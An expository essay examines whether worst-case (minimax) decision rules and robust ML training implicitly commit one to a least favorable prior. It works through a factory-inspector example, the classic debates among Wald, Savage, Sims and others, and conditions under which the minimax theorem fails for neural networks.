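# Whether Worst-Case Training Amounts to a Disguised Choice of Prior

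## Worst-case rules, Bayes rules and least favorable priors

Statistical decision theory studies how to act when the result of an action depends on something the person acting does not know. Abraham Wald laid its foundations in the 1940s, and his *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949) extended the main results to most of the statistical problems then in the literature. A Bayesian starts from a probability distribution over the unknown facts, called a prior, and picks whatever does best on average under it. Someone who has no prior, or does not trust the one available, can instead pick whatever does best in the worst case. A theorem shows that, under known conditions, this worst-case choice is also the best choice on average for one particular prior, called the least favorable prior.

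The theorem matters for machine learning because engineers often train systems against the worst case, for instance on the hardest group of examples rather than the average example. Some conclude that such training is a disguised choice of prior. Others reply that the least favorable prior changes with the losses, the available actions and the amount of data, so it doesn't represent anyone's belief. Judging between these views requires a few definitions, illustrated here with a factory part.

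### The inspector's problem

The part is either sound or cracked. An inspector can ship it or hold it back, at these costs:

| | Part is sound | Part is cracked |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | 0 | 4 |
| Hold | 1 | 0 |

The *state*, θ, is the condition of the part, and the *action*, a, is what the inspector does. The *loss*, L(θ, a), is a number that measures how bad an action is in a given state. For example, L(cracked, ship) = 4.

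An inspector usually has some *data*, x, such as a reading from a scan. The data come from a distribution P_θ that depends on the state θ, since cracked parts give bad readings more often than sound ones do. A *decision rule*, δ, assigns to each possible reading x an action δ(x), which may be a lottery over actions. The *risk* of a rule in a given state is its expected loss, averaged over the data and any lottery: R(θ, δ) = E_θ[L(θ, δ(x))]. A rule therefore has a separate risk for each state, and one rule can have lower risk than another in some states and higher risk in others.

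In the simplest version of the problem, there is no scan, so a rule is just the probability p of shipping the part. Its risk is 1 − p if the part is sound and 4p if it is cracked.

*Regret* is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice for the true state, or L(θ, a) − min over a′ of L(θ, a′). The inspector's best choice has zero loss in either state (ship the sound part, hold the cracked one), so regret equals loss here. The two differ in problems where even the best choice has a positive loss in some states.

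### Best in the worst case and best on average

A *minimax rule* is one whose highest risk over all states is as low as possible. It attains

min over δ of max over θ of R(θ, δ).

An inspector who always ships can lose 4, and one who always holds can lose 1. Randomizing gives a smaller worst-case expected loss than either. If the inspector ships with probability p, the expected loss is 1 − p on a sound part and 4p on a cracked one. Raising p lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when 1 − p = 4p, which gives p = 1/5. The minimax inspector therefore ships with probability 1/5 and has an expected loss of 0.8 whether the part is sound or cracked.

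A *prior*, π, is a probability distribution over states, held before the data come in. The average of a rule's risks, weighted by the prior, is r(π, δ) = Σ π(θ) R(θ, δ). A *Bayes rule* for π is any rule δ that minimizes this average. (It is a way of deciding, not to be confused with Bayes' theorem, which describes how to update probabilities.) If the inspector gives probability q to "sound", the average risk is 4(1 − q) for shipping and q for holding. The Bayes rule is to hold when q is below 0.8 and to ship when q is above it.

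A Bayesian ranks decision rules the same way by loss as by regret, which is the loss minus the loss of the best choice for that state. Lim and Park (2026) explain in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that this is because the subtracted loss does not depend on the rule being evaluated. The subtraction can matter a good deal to someone guarding against the worst case, since it can change which state is the worst.

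Some priors leave the inspector with an easier decision than others:

| Probability of "sound" | Average loss from shipping | Average loss from holding | Best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A *least favorable prior* is one under which even the best rule has the highest average risk. It attains

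max over π of min over δ of r(π, δ).

For the inspector it puts 0.8 on "sound" and 0.2 on "cracked".

The name is apt to mislead. The most pessimistic prior in this problem would be certainty that the part is cracked, since the loss of 4 lies only there. Yet an inspector with that prior has no difficulty at all: hold the part and lose nothing. The least favorable prior gives four-fifths of its probability to the good news. What sets it apart is that it makes the decision as hard as it can be. Shipping a cracked part costs four times as much as holding a sound one, so the two options balance only when sound parts are four times as likely as cracked ones. (Other costs would put the balance elsewhere.)

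Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, generalize this idea. They treat the best attainable average loss, the last column of the table, as a measure of the uncertainty in a distribution, relative to the decision at hand. A least favorable prior is then one with maximum uncertainty. When the loss is the logarithmic penalty on probability forecasts, the measure is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Hoff's (2013) lecture notes, *Minimax estimation*, build the same intuition from estimating a success rate θ after n trials. The observed frequency has variance θ(1 − θ)/n, which is largest at θ = 1/2, so a prior chosen to make estimation difficult should put more weight near 1/2, where θ is harder to estimate but not otherwise worse.

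### The game against nature

The figure 0.8 has now turned up twice, once as the lowest worst-case loss and once as the highest best-attainable average. Half of the explanation is elementary. An average never exceeds a maximum, so whatever the prior, the lowest average risk under it cannot exceed the minimax risk. Every prior thus supplies a floor, as Hoff points out. A fifty-fifty prior is enough to prove that no rule of the inspector's can guarantee a loss below 0.5. Taking the highest such floor gives

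max over π of min over δ of r(π, δ) ≤ min over δ of max over θ of R(θ, δ).

The standard version of the *minimax theorem* turns this inequality into an equality, and guarantees that a least favorable prior exists, when there are finitely many states and the rules include lotteries (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022, *Statistical Minimax Theorems via Nonstandard Analysis*). The lotteries are necessary because an inspector who could not randomize could guarantee no better than 1, by always holding, which would leave a gap of 0.2. With infinitely many states, the equality needs further conditions and sometimes fails.

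The result descends from a theorem that John von Neumann proved for games in 1928, and statisticians still explain it as a game. The decision maker picks a rule, and a fictional opponent called Nature picks a prior. The decision maker's loss is the average risk, which is also Nature's gain, so the game is *zero-sum*. On the left side of the inequality, Nature moves first and the decision maker responds. On the right side, the order is reversed. When the two sides are equal, moving second brings no advantage.

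A *saddle point* is a pair (π₀, δ₀), a prior and a rule, each of which is a best response to the other. Writing V for r(π₀, δ₀), the condition is that for every prior π and every rule δ

r(π, δ₀) ≤ V ≤ r(π₀, δ).

Neither side can gain by moving alone. Everything needed about minimax rules and priors then follows in four steps, which condense the proof in Grünwald and Dawid:

1. By the right-hand inequality, no rule has a lower average risk under π₀ than δ₀ has. So δ₀ is a Bayes rule for π₀.
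2. By the left-hand inequality, applied to priors that are certain of one state, δ₀ never has a risk above V. Any other rule δ has a highest risk of at least r(π₀, δ), which is at least V. So δ₀ is a minimax rule.
3. Under any other prior π, the best attainable average risk is at most r(π, δ₀), which is at most V. Under π₀ it is exactly V. So π₀ is least favorable.
4. If δ₁ is another minimax rule, its highest risk is also V, so its average risk under π₀ is at most V. No rule does better than V under π₀, so δ₁ is a Bayes rule for π₀ too.

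The fourth step generalizes the statement. Given a saddle point, *every* minimax rule is a Bayes rule for the least favorable prior. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025), which is about selecting priors, includes this as a lemma.

For the inspector, δ₀ is shipping with probability 1/5 and π₀ is the prior with 0.8 on "sound". The rule loses 0.8 in each state, so its expected loss is 0.8 under any prior. Under π₀, shipping, holding and every lottery between them also have an expected loss of 0.8, so both inequalities hold with equality. Always shipping is therefore a Bayes rule for π₀ too, although its worst-case loss is 4. Grünwald and Dawid observe the same thing about guessing a binary outcome, where every guess is optimal under a fifty-fifty prior but only the even lottery is minimax. The inference therefore goes only from minimax rule to Bayes rule, and someone who knew only the inspector's prior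 could not recover the rule from it.

Nobody has to supply the least favorable prior beforehand, because the minimax problem itself determines it. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), a study of when an experiment is worth its cost, describes this prior as Nature's optimal *mixed strategy* (in game theory, a lottery over moves). The inspector's 0.8, for example, was calculated from the table of costs, without any record of how often parts crack.

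### Worst-case training

Ordinary training fits a system to do well on average over its training data. Worst-case training fits it to do as well as possible on the hardest distribution, group or environment in a given set. The general form is called distributionally robust optimization. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The designer specifies an *ambiguity set* of distributions that the data might follow. Often it contains everything within some distance of a *nominal distribution*, the best guess from past data. Training then seeks the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in the set. In this game, nature's move is to choose a distribution. If the set also contains all mixtures of its members,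 any lottery over them is equivalent to a single distribution in the set, and a single least favorable distribution can serve as the prior.

Worst-group training divides the examples into groups, such as demographic categories, and minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, write the problem as a minimum over models and a maximum over group weights. The algorithm alternates between improving the model on the weighted data and raising the weights of the groups with high loss. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, so they have the form of a prior over groups, and they serve as one here. For any fixed model, the worst weighting can put all the weight on one group, just as "cracked" is the worst state for an inspector who always ships. That weighting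 need not be the least favorable prior, which is the weighting that makes the lowest average loss any model can achieve as high as possible.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to language models by grouping mathematical problems according to how often the model currently solves them and letting an adversary shift weight toward the groups with high loss. Across three model sizes, this raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 9 to 13 percent relative to standard training. The groups change as the model improves, so the weights do not refer to a fixed list of states.

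Training on perturbed inputs guards against small changes that fool a model, such as stickers that keep a vision system from recognizing a stop sign. In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026), an adversary has a budget ε and, for each training input, finds the point within distance ε where the model's loss is highest. The paper analyzes an idealized version in which the classifier can be almost any function and the adversary shifts the whole distribution of inputs without changing the frequency of each class. A saddle point in this version pairs a robust classifier with an optimal attack, which is a distribution of shifted inputs. This distribution plays the part of the prior, because the robust classifier is an ordinary best classifier for data drawn from it. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) combines perturbation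 with reweighting by perturbing the vectors that represent words inside the model and then giving extra weight to the examples with the highest loss.

For agents that learn by acting, the worst case is taken over a set of environments. Training environments are usually drawn from a fixed distribution. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares this practice with methods in which an adversary keeps changing the distribution to raise the agent's regret. In its example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. On the fixed distribution, a mouse that runs to the corner scores almost as well as one that looks for the cheese. The adversary can raise the corner-running mouse's regret by moving the cheese. The adversary's distribution over environments corresponds to the prior.

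These methods use regret because an adversary rewarded for difficulty alone could fill the training set with environments no agent can solve, where there is nothing to learn. Regret in those environments is zero, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing them. *SPADE* (2026), which pits an environment designer against a reasoning agent, makes this argument. It also proves that if one policy is optimal in every environment, it forms an equilibrium with any distribution of environments. That policy has zero regret everywhere, so every prior is least favorable.

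## The argument that a robust rule hides a prior

Nobody disputes the theorem that minimax rules are, under known conditions, Bayes rules. The dispute is over what people commit themselves to when they adopt such a rule. The case for saying that they commit themselves to a prior has three premises:

1. Every worst-case-optimal rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.
2. Whoever adopts a rule that is optimal under a prior has in effect adopted that prior.
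3. Whoever adopts a prior must defend it as a statement of belief.

If all three hold, worst-case training is a choice of prior, and engineers should judge it as one.

People can draw three conclusions of increasing strength from this argument. Suppose an engineer trains a diagnostic model to do as well as possible on the worst-off group of patients, and the least favorable weighting puts 40 percent on a group that makes up 2 percent of patients. The weakest conclusion is that the model is also the best one for a population in which that group makes up 40 percent. This is a mathematical equivalence that follows from Premise 1 alone, and it implies nothing about anyone's opinions. The second conclusion is that the engineer must justify training as if the group were twenty times its actual size. The reason could be a forecast, such as that the clinic is about to open in a new district, or it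 could be that mistakes about these patients do more harm. The strongest conclusion is that the engineer, or the model, has a credence of 0.4 that the next patient belongs to the group.

The words "in effect" in premise 2 are ambiguous. They could mean only that people who adopt the rule act as someone with that prior would, which adds little to premise 1, or that these people really hold the prior. The claim about belief needs the second meaning, which requires a separate argument.

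### From Wald's tool to Savage's doctrine

The equivalence goes back to Wald. In *Basic Ideas of a General Theory of Statistical Decision Rules*, an address to the 1950 International Congress of Mathematicians, he began explaining the name "least favorable" by saying that if a prior "actually exists and is known to the statistician", a Bayes rule for it is a satisfactory solution. He then gave conditions under which every minimax rule is a Bayes rule. "To avoid any possibility of a misunderstanding", he added that priors served him "merely as mathematical tools" and that he did not postulate the existence of one. A prior that exists and is known sounds more like a fact about the world, such as the proportion of parts that crack, than like a state of mind. On this view, someone with a minimax rule may have no prior.

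Leonard Savage, who had built a theory of probability on people's preferences, thought priors much harder to avoid. He made the case at a 1959 meeting in London, whose proceedings were published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). He took the simplest problem, a choice between two actions when one of two facts holds, as in the inspector's problem. Any rule for using a scan has two error probabilities, where α is the chance of holding a part if it is sound and β is the chance of shipping a part if it is cracked. The usual view was that choosing among the available pairs of α and β is a matter of taste, like choosing among combinations of bread and wine.

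Savage replied that the inspector's preferences are far more constrained than that. If the inspector is indifferent between two rules, the inspector should not mind letting a coin toss pick one. Tossing the coin is a third rule, whose error pair lies on the straight line between the other two, so the inspector must be indifferent to that one as well. Similar reasoning makes all the lines of indifference straight and parallel. Only their slope is left to taste. The slope is the rate at which the inspector would accept more of one error for less of the other, and once the costs are fixed, it determines a prior. With probability q on "sound", the inspector's average loss is qα + 4(1 − q)β. An inspector who is indifferent to trading one percentage point more of β for one point less of α must have q = 4(1 − q), or q = 0.8.

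This is a good argument for premise 2 if the person's preferences pass the coin test. Someone who ranks rules only by their worst case fails it. With the inspector's costs, the pairs (α = 0.4, β = 0) and (α = 0, β = 0.1) both have a highest risk of 0.4. Tossing a coin between them gives α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, with a highest risk of 0.2. The worst-case inspector is therefore indifferent between the two rules but prefers the coin toss to either, and no prior yields that ranking. The top-ranked rule may still be a Bayes rule. Savage called minimax "quite unreasonable" for such problems and said only that this was not hard to see, but his own indifference argument gives a reason.

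Savage is therefore hard to cite in support of the claim that minimax hides a prior. In his account, a prior belongs to a coherent system of choices and stays the same for every conceivable experiment on a question. I. J. Good, another participant, urged statisticians to think through the possible results beforehand and settle on a single prior, though he conceded that this might be very difficult. C. A. B. Smith agreed that anyone who obeys a few axioms of consistency must behave as if they had priors, but added that no one is absolutely consistent.

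### What it takes to defend a prior

The statistician Joseph Kadane states premise 3 bluntly in *Exploration of Old Ideas* (2020). He holds that a prior expresses the analyst's beliefs, which readers may not share, so the analyst should explain and defend the reasoning behind them. He writes that the purpose of priors derived from a formula is "to escape from the responsibility to give an opinion and justify it", and that they cut off a useful discussion of what it is reasonable to believe. He is criticizing the default priors of "objective" Bayesian statistics, but the complaint also applies to least favorable priors, because they are derived from a formula too.

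Kadane's own practice is more permissive than premise 3, however. In legal work he thinks of himself as modeling an impartial arbitrator and looks for priors that are fair to the parties. He would have to defend such a prior, but he could do so without claiming that it matches his private opinion of the case. Savage had once justified minimax on comparable grounds. In a 1951 review of Wald's work, he suggested that a group whose members disagree could minimize the highest regret, so that whoever gives up the most gives up as little as possible. A prior that would rationalize the group's choice may match no member's credences. (Savage lost faith in the project, and ten years later he called the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".)

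George Barnard offered a different kind of defense in the discussion that Savage and colleagues published. He accepted priors but rejected the psychological interpretation of them. When a decision recurs, as in factory inspection, he took the prior to be each state's long-run frequency. If nobody knows the frequencies, finding the best rule is like solving 10x + y = 21 for x. One can guess that y is small and conclude that x is about 2, but the equation alone doesn't determine x. Whoever guesses the frequencies most accurately gets the best rule, so an inspector should rely on past records of the parts rather than on his own beliefs, however sincere. Barnard regarded minimax as part of a "misguided search for general principles" that would remove a real indeterminacy.

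### Inspecting the implied prior

After economists began applying minimax methods to the decisions of central bankers who doubt their own models, the economist Christopher Sims replied in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) that minimax is a shortcut to a Bayesian analysis, not an improvement on one. Shortcuts can be useful, since even people who write down a prior rarely work out every dependence among the things they are unsure of. More often, people skip the prior and follow procedures that look reasonable. They may never realize that these procedures imply beliefs they would firmly reject if they saw them stated.

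On this account, a minimax calculation is an automatic way of generating a prior and belongs with the default priors statisticians already use. It can be worth doing because it may turn up a prior that is fairly close to what the decision makers believe, yet leads to a very different decision from the one they had in mind. They should then compare that prior, whenever possible, with a more direct assessment of their beliefs, and discard it if it obviously makes no sense.

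The inspector's minimax rule, for instance, implies a probability of 0.2 that the part is cracked. Suppose the inspector thinks that about one part in a thousand is cracked. Under that belief, always shipping has an average loss of 0.004, while the minimax rule has its usual average loss of 0.8, 200 times as much. By Sims's test, the inspector should reject the minimax rule. An inspector who thinks that one part in six is cracked would have less reason to object, since the lowest possible average loss is then about 0.67.

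The test doesn't require a precise prior. Someone who can't say whether the rate of cracks is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand can still see that one in five is wrong. This matters because people often turn to minimax when they can't name a prior. But an inspector with no idea how common cracks are can't judge whether 0.2 is reasonable, so Sims's procedure is inconclusive.

Sims also wants a stricter standard for a central bank than for someone buying a washing machine, and he complains that some of the literature blurs the difference between describing how people choose and advising them how to choose. He notes that minimax choices made separately in each situation can add up to a set of bets that is certain to lose. None of this depends on the claim that adopting a rule means believing its prior. Sims asks decision makers to compare the implied prior with their actual beliefs because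 the two can differ.

### An instruction or an explanation

The question came up again in 2014, in an online argument between Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a prominent advocate of Bayesian reasoning. Steinhardt granted that many non-Bayesian methods match a Bayesian one for a suitable prior, but he objected that "be Bayesian" does not specify which prior to use. Another reader argued that if every non-Bayesian method is worse than some Bayesian one, the best method must be Bayesian. Steinhardt answered that this still leaves an infinite family of Bayesian methods to choose from, whereas "play the minimax decision rule" is a full prescription and had led to a decision.

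A special case of one of Steinhardt's examples shows the difference. Someone knows only that a loaded die averages 4.5 in the long run and has to announce probabilities for its six faces. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the face that comes up. In the only minimax answer, the probabilities rise by a constant ratio, from about 0.05 for a one to about 0.35 for a six, and the expected penalty is the same for every die with that average. Someone told only to have some prior could announce almost any probabilities.

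Yudkowsky replied that Bayesianism was supposed to be a "coherent background epistemology", not a toolbox of algorithms. When a frequentist algorithm works, he expected there to be a Bayesian explanation. He had no objection to using such algorithms, and said he would try a standard one on a challenge problem that Steinhardt had posed. But he held that a principle that inherently leads to guaranteed losses must give some wrong answers, even with unlimited computing power. To change his mind, someone would have to refute several theorems and produce a rival theory that survived the same scrutiny. Steinhardt was unmoved by the threat of guaranteed losses, and said he would rather spend his time trying to correspond with reality than trying to be internally consistent.

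Steinhardt wanted to know what to do and Yudkowsky wanted to know why a method works, so both could be right. But a least favorable prior is a poor explanation. If one part in a thousand cracks, the minimax rule is still optimal for someone who expects one in five to crack, but that doesn't explain how the rule performs in the factory. A Bayesian explanation of a method's success needs a prior that has some relation to how often the parts actually crack.

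Steinhardt reached the rule in a different way, but that doesn't settle much either. Someone who always buys the second-cheapest insurance policy may never think about floods, but the policy still either covers them or doesn't. The buyer has reason to check which, and may have made a bad purchase. Similarly, Steinhardt's reply counts against the claim about belief, but anyone who uses the rule still has to justify it.

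### Whether the argument proves too much

Both men brought up the *complete class theorem*, which poses a problem for premise 2. One rule is uniformly better than another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule is uniformly better. A class of rules is *complete* if every rule outside it has a uniformly better one inside. Wald reported that, among rules with bounded risk, the Bayes rules form a complete class under the same conditions that make every minimax rule a Bayes rule. Every admissible rule with bounded risk is then a Bayes rule for some prior. Under weaker conditions, it may be Bayes only in the limit, meaning that the gap between its average risk and the lowest attainable average risk shrinks to zero along some sequence of priors.

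To see how little this excludes, give the inspector a scan that is right nine times in ten, whether the part is sound or cracked. Leaving lotteries aside, there are four rules:

| Rule | Risk if sound | Risk if cracked | Probability of "sound" for which it is a Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ship | 0 | 4 | 0.97 and above |
| Follow the scan | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.31 to 0.97 |
| Always hold | 1 | 0 | 0.31 and below |
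| Do the opposite of the scan | 0.9 | 3.6 | None |

The only rule without an as-if prior is the perverse one, which does worse than following the scan in both states. An inspector who relies on the scan completely has an as-if prior, and so does one who never looks at it. Having such a prior shows that no other rule does better in every state, but it does little to distinguish one sensible method from another. If adopting a rule amounts to adopting a prior, then nearly every competent statistician has adopted one, including those who reject priors on principle, and the the argument would not be a special problem for worst-case training.

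The last column raises a further problem. Following the scan is optimal for an inspector who gives "sound" a probability of 0.4 and also for one who gives it 0.9. Taken literally, premise 2 implies that anyone who follows the scan has adopted both priors, which is impossible if adopting a prior means believing it. At most, we can infer a range of priors from the rule.

Even when a rule is best under only one weighting, an observer can't infer the engineer's probabilities from it without knowing the engineer's losses, because only the product of probability and loss affects which model is best. Suppose a diagnostic model is best when the small group makes up 40 percent of patients and all errors count equally. The same model is also best for an engineer who believes the group makes up 2 percent of patients but counts errors on its members about 33 times as heavily.

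Bayesians can accept all this and draw the opposite lesson. If every sensible method has an as-if prior, it is better to choose the prior openly than to acquire it by accident. Savage told the London meeting that "the difficulty of a choice does not make it escapable". He also thought the choice is often easier than it looks, since people may need to fix their rate of exchange between errors only to within a factor of 5, 10 or even 100. The inspector's scan is an example, because following it is the best rule whenever the odds on "sound" lie between 4 to 9 and 36 to 1, a factor of 81. This wide range made it hard to infer a belief from the rule, but it also makes the rule easy to defend to people who disagree about how often parts crack.

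Choosing a prior openly is also difficult because, as Steinhardt pointed out, people can write down a prior without understanding how it behaves. A worst-case guarantee may be easier to understand. Without the scan, the minimax inspector can promise an expected loss of 0.8 whatever the proportion of cracked parts, and can defend that promise in public without estimating the proportion. But judging whether the guarantee is worthwhile requires at least a rough idea of how often parts crack. If always shipping would average a loss of 0.004 per part, the guarantee makes the expected loss 200 times as large.

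## When a worst-case rule is a Bayes rule and when it is not

The inspector's minimax rule is a Bayes rule, but a small change to the problem makes premise 1 false. Suppose the inspector can also repair the part, with a loss of 0.9 whether or not it is cracked, and the factory forbids lotteries. Repairing is then the minimax rule, since its loss is always 0.9, while holding can lead to a loss of 1 and shipping to a loss of 4. Yet no prior makes repairing the best choice, because whatever the probability of a crack, either shipping or holding has an average loss of 0.8 or less.

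If the factory lets the inspector randomize again, the premise holds again. The inspector can then guarantee 0.8 by shipping with probability 1/5 and holding otherwise, so repairing is no longer minimax.

### What the theorem requires

Lotteries matter because they let the decision maker average any two rules. Under a *convex* loss, the decision maker can average the actions themselves instead, because the loss from the average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses. Suppose the loss is squared error and the true success rate is 0.5. Tossing a coin between the estimates 0.2 and 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.05, but announcing their average, 0.4, has a loss of 0.01. People who estimate quantities under squared error therefore don't need lotteries.

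With infinitely many states or actions, the theorem requires other conditions in addition to averaging. *Quantum Minimax Theorem* (Tanaka, 2018), which extends the theorem to measurements of quantum systems, uses typical ones. The available rules must form a closed and convex set. The sets of states and actions must be *compact*, which roughly means that they are bounded and contain their own limits. The loss must also never jump upward in the limit. Under assumptions of this kind, a least favorable prior exists and every minimax rule is a Bayes rule for it.

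A standard example without compactness is the measurement of an unknown length θ, which could be any real number. The instrument's errors follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the loss is squared error. Reporting the reading x has a risk of 1 whatever the length is. If θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², the Bayes rule shrinks the reading to xτ²/(1 + τ²), and its average risk is also τ²/(1 + τ²). That is 0.5 when τ = 1, 0.99 when τ = 10 and 0.9999 when τ = 100. Each of these numbers is a lower bound on the worst-case risk of every rule, and the bounds approach 1 as τ grows, so reporting the reading is minimax. But no prior makes the Bayes rule's average risk equal to 1, so, as Hoff points out, there is no least favorable prior. Reporting x unshrunk would require a prior spread evenly over the whole line, and the total probability of such a prior could not be 1.

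This failure seems harmless when there is only one length to measure, because a Bayesian with a very wide prior would report almost the same number. It matters more with three or more lengths. Reporting all the readings is still minimax for total squared error, but certain rules that shrink the readings have lower risk whatever the true lengths are. Their advantage approaches zero as the true lengths grow, so their worst-case risk is no lower.

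If the instrument's variance is also unknown and has no upper limit, every rule has infinite worst-case risk and is therefore trivially minimax. This includes doubling the reading, even though no prior makes doubling the reading better than reporting it. Hoff prefers to fix this by dividing the squared error by the variance.

Real lengths have limits, and if θ must lie in a known bounded interval, a least favorable prior does exist. But reporting the raw reading is then no longer minimax, so the premise holds only for a different rule.

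### One prior, many rules

The inspector's least favorable prior doesn't determine the rule, because shipping and holding have the same expected loss under it. Rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of tie. Suppose the loss is 1 for a defeat, 0 for a draw and −1 for a win. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every move and every random mix of moves has an expected loss of 0, so all of them are Bayes rules for the uniform prior.

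Only one Bayes rule in rock-paper-scissors is minimax. Suppose a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The expected loss is r − s against paper, p − r against scissors and s − p against rock. These sum to zero, so the largest is above zero unless all three are zero, which requires r = p = s. Always choosing rock is also a Bayes rule, but an opponent who notices can win every round by choosing paper.

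Both ties have the same cause. A lottery's expected loss is the average of the expected losses of its actions, so a lottery can be a Bayes rule under a given prior only if every action in it is one too. When the minimax rule has to randomize, it therefore ties with each of those actions under the least favorable prior, and the only reason to randomize is to guard against other priors.

Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, distinguish two versions of the theorem for prediction from data. In the weak version, some Bayes rule for the hardest distribution is the robust rule. In the strong version, every Bayes rule for that distribution is robust, but this requires the best prediction to change continuously with the distribution. It does under squared error but not under *0–1 loss*, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. There, the best guess flips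 when a label's probability passes from 0.49 to 0.51. Only the weak version applies to 0–1 loss, and the robust classifier that Farnia and Tse derive makes randomized predictions.

Besides ties, a prior can leave the Bayes rule undetermined by giving a state zero probability. In an example of Tanaka's, Alice sends Bob one of three quantum states and Bob has to say which. The first two are easy to confuse, but Bob can always identify the third with a suitable measurement. The least favorable prior puts probability 1/2 on each of the first two states and zero on the third. With the minimax measurement, Bob errs about 15 percent of the time on the first two states and never on the third. If he replaced every guess of "third" with one of the other two, his average loss under this prior would be the same, so the new rule would also be Bayes, even though it would always be wrong on the third state.

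### One rule, many priors

The inspector's scan showed that one rule can be best under a range of priors. The same is true when someone sees x successes in n trials and estimates the success rate θ under squared error. The Bayes estimate is the average of θ given the data, which is

E[θ^(x+1) (1 − θ)^(n−x)] / E[θ^x (1 − θ)^(n−x)],

where both averages are taken over the prior. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of θ up to n + 1. The estimate therefore depends on the prior only through its first n + 1 *moments*, the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^(n+1). Any two priors that agree on these moments lead to the same estimates for every possible x. The minimax estimator in this problem is a Bayes rule for a Beta prior, a standard smooth distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, but it is equally a Bayes rule for every other prior with the same first n + 1 moments.

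Tanaka (2018), in *An analytic example of latent information prior*, works out a case small enough to check by hand. A forecaster sees one trial, which succeeds with unknown probability θ, and must announce the probability that the next one succeeds. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the announced probabilities are from the true ones. The only non-randomized minimax rule is to announce 4/5 after a success and 1/5 after a failure. This is the Bayes rule for a prior exactly when the prior has mean 1/2 and second moment 2/5. After a success, for example, the Bayes forecast is E[θ²]/E[θ] = (2/5)/(1/2) = 4/5.

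Two very different priors meet this condition. One is the smooth Beta(1/3, 1/3), which gives no probability to any exact value of θ. The other puts 3/10 on θ = 0, 2/5 on θ = 1/2 and 3/10 on θ = 1, so it gives a 60 percent probability to trials that always turn out the same way. Both priors lead to the same forecast after one trial. After two successes and a failure, however, the three-point prior leaves only θ = 1/2, so the forecast is 1/2, whereas the Beta prior leads to a forecast of 7/11, or about 0.64.

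Only the three-point prior is least favorable. The minimax rule has its highest risk, about 0.22, at 0, 1/2 and 1 and lower risk in between, so its average risk is lower under any prior that puts weight elsewhere. The theorem can be said to pick out the three-point prior only in the sense that it is the hardest for the forecaster. The forecaster's announcements do not distinguish it from the Beta prior.

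### Why a neural network may have no saddle point

Premise 1 also holds for worst-case training when a model has a few well-behaved parameters. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, prove that if the loss is continuous and convex in the parameters, and the parameter set and ambiguity set are both convex and compact, then the worst-case solution minimizes the average loss under some distribution in the ambiguity set. More recently, *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (2025) proves that a saddle point exists for a quadratic approximation to a worst-group objective.

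Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition. The usual losses are convex in a network's predictions, but a third network of the same size can't generally reproduce the average of two networks' predictions. Averaging the two networks' parameters doesn't generally produce that average either. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one number and then by another returns the input unchanged when its parameters are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but returns zero when they are averaged to (0, 0).

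Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with a single parameter and two training examples. The worst-case solution has a highest loss of 0.6. Minimizing the weighted loss gives a different setting, with a highest loss of 1.0, no matter how the two examples are weighted. The worst-case solution, like the repair option without lotteries, is a compromise that is never best on average.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies whether weighting the tasks can reach every optimal trade-off in two-layer linear networks that learn several tasks through a shared layer. If the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once, and any weighting finds this solution. If the layer is narrower, the network has to trade the tasks off against each other, and there can be balanced solutions that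 no weighting reaches, even though no other solution does better on one task without doing worse on another. In one experiment, networks with a shared layer of width one predicted the torques of three robot arms. The researchers tried 100,000 random weightings, and the results clustered where the network did well on one or two arms and badly on the rest. Two methods that don't fix the weights in advance found balanced solutions.

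Worst-case training aims to balance losses, since lowering the highest loss often means letting others rise toward it. The experiment therefore bears on premise 1, even though neither of the two methods minimizes the worst loss. It is unclear how far the experiment applies to large nonlinear networks. According to Hu, Xian and colleagues, *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found no gain from specialized methods over well-tuned weights on popular deep learning tasks. Proofs are difficult even for tiny models, and *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) is devoted to worst-group training of a single neuron.

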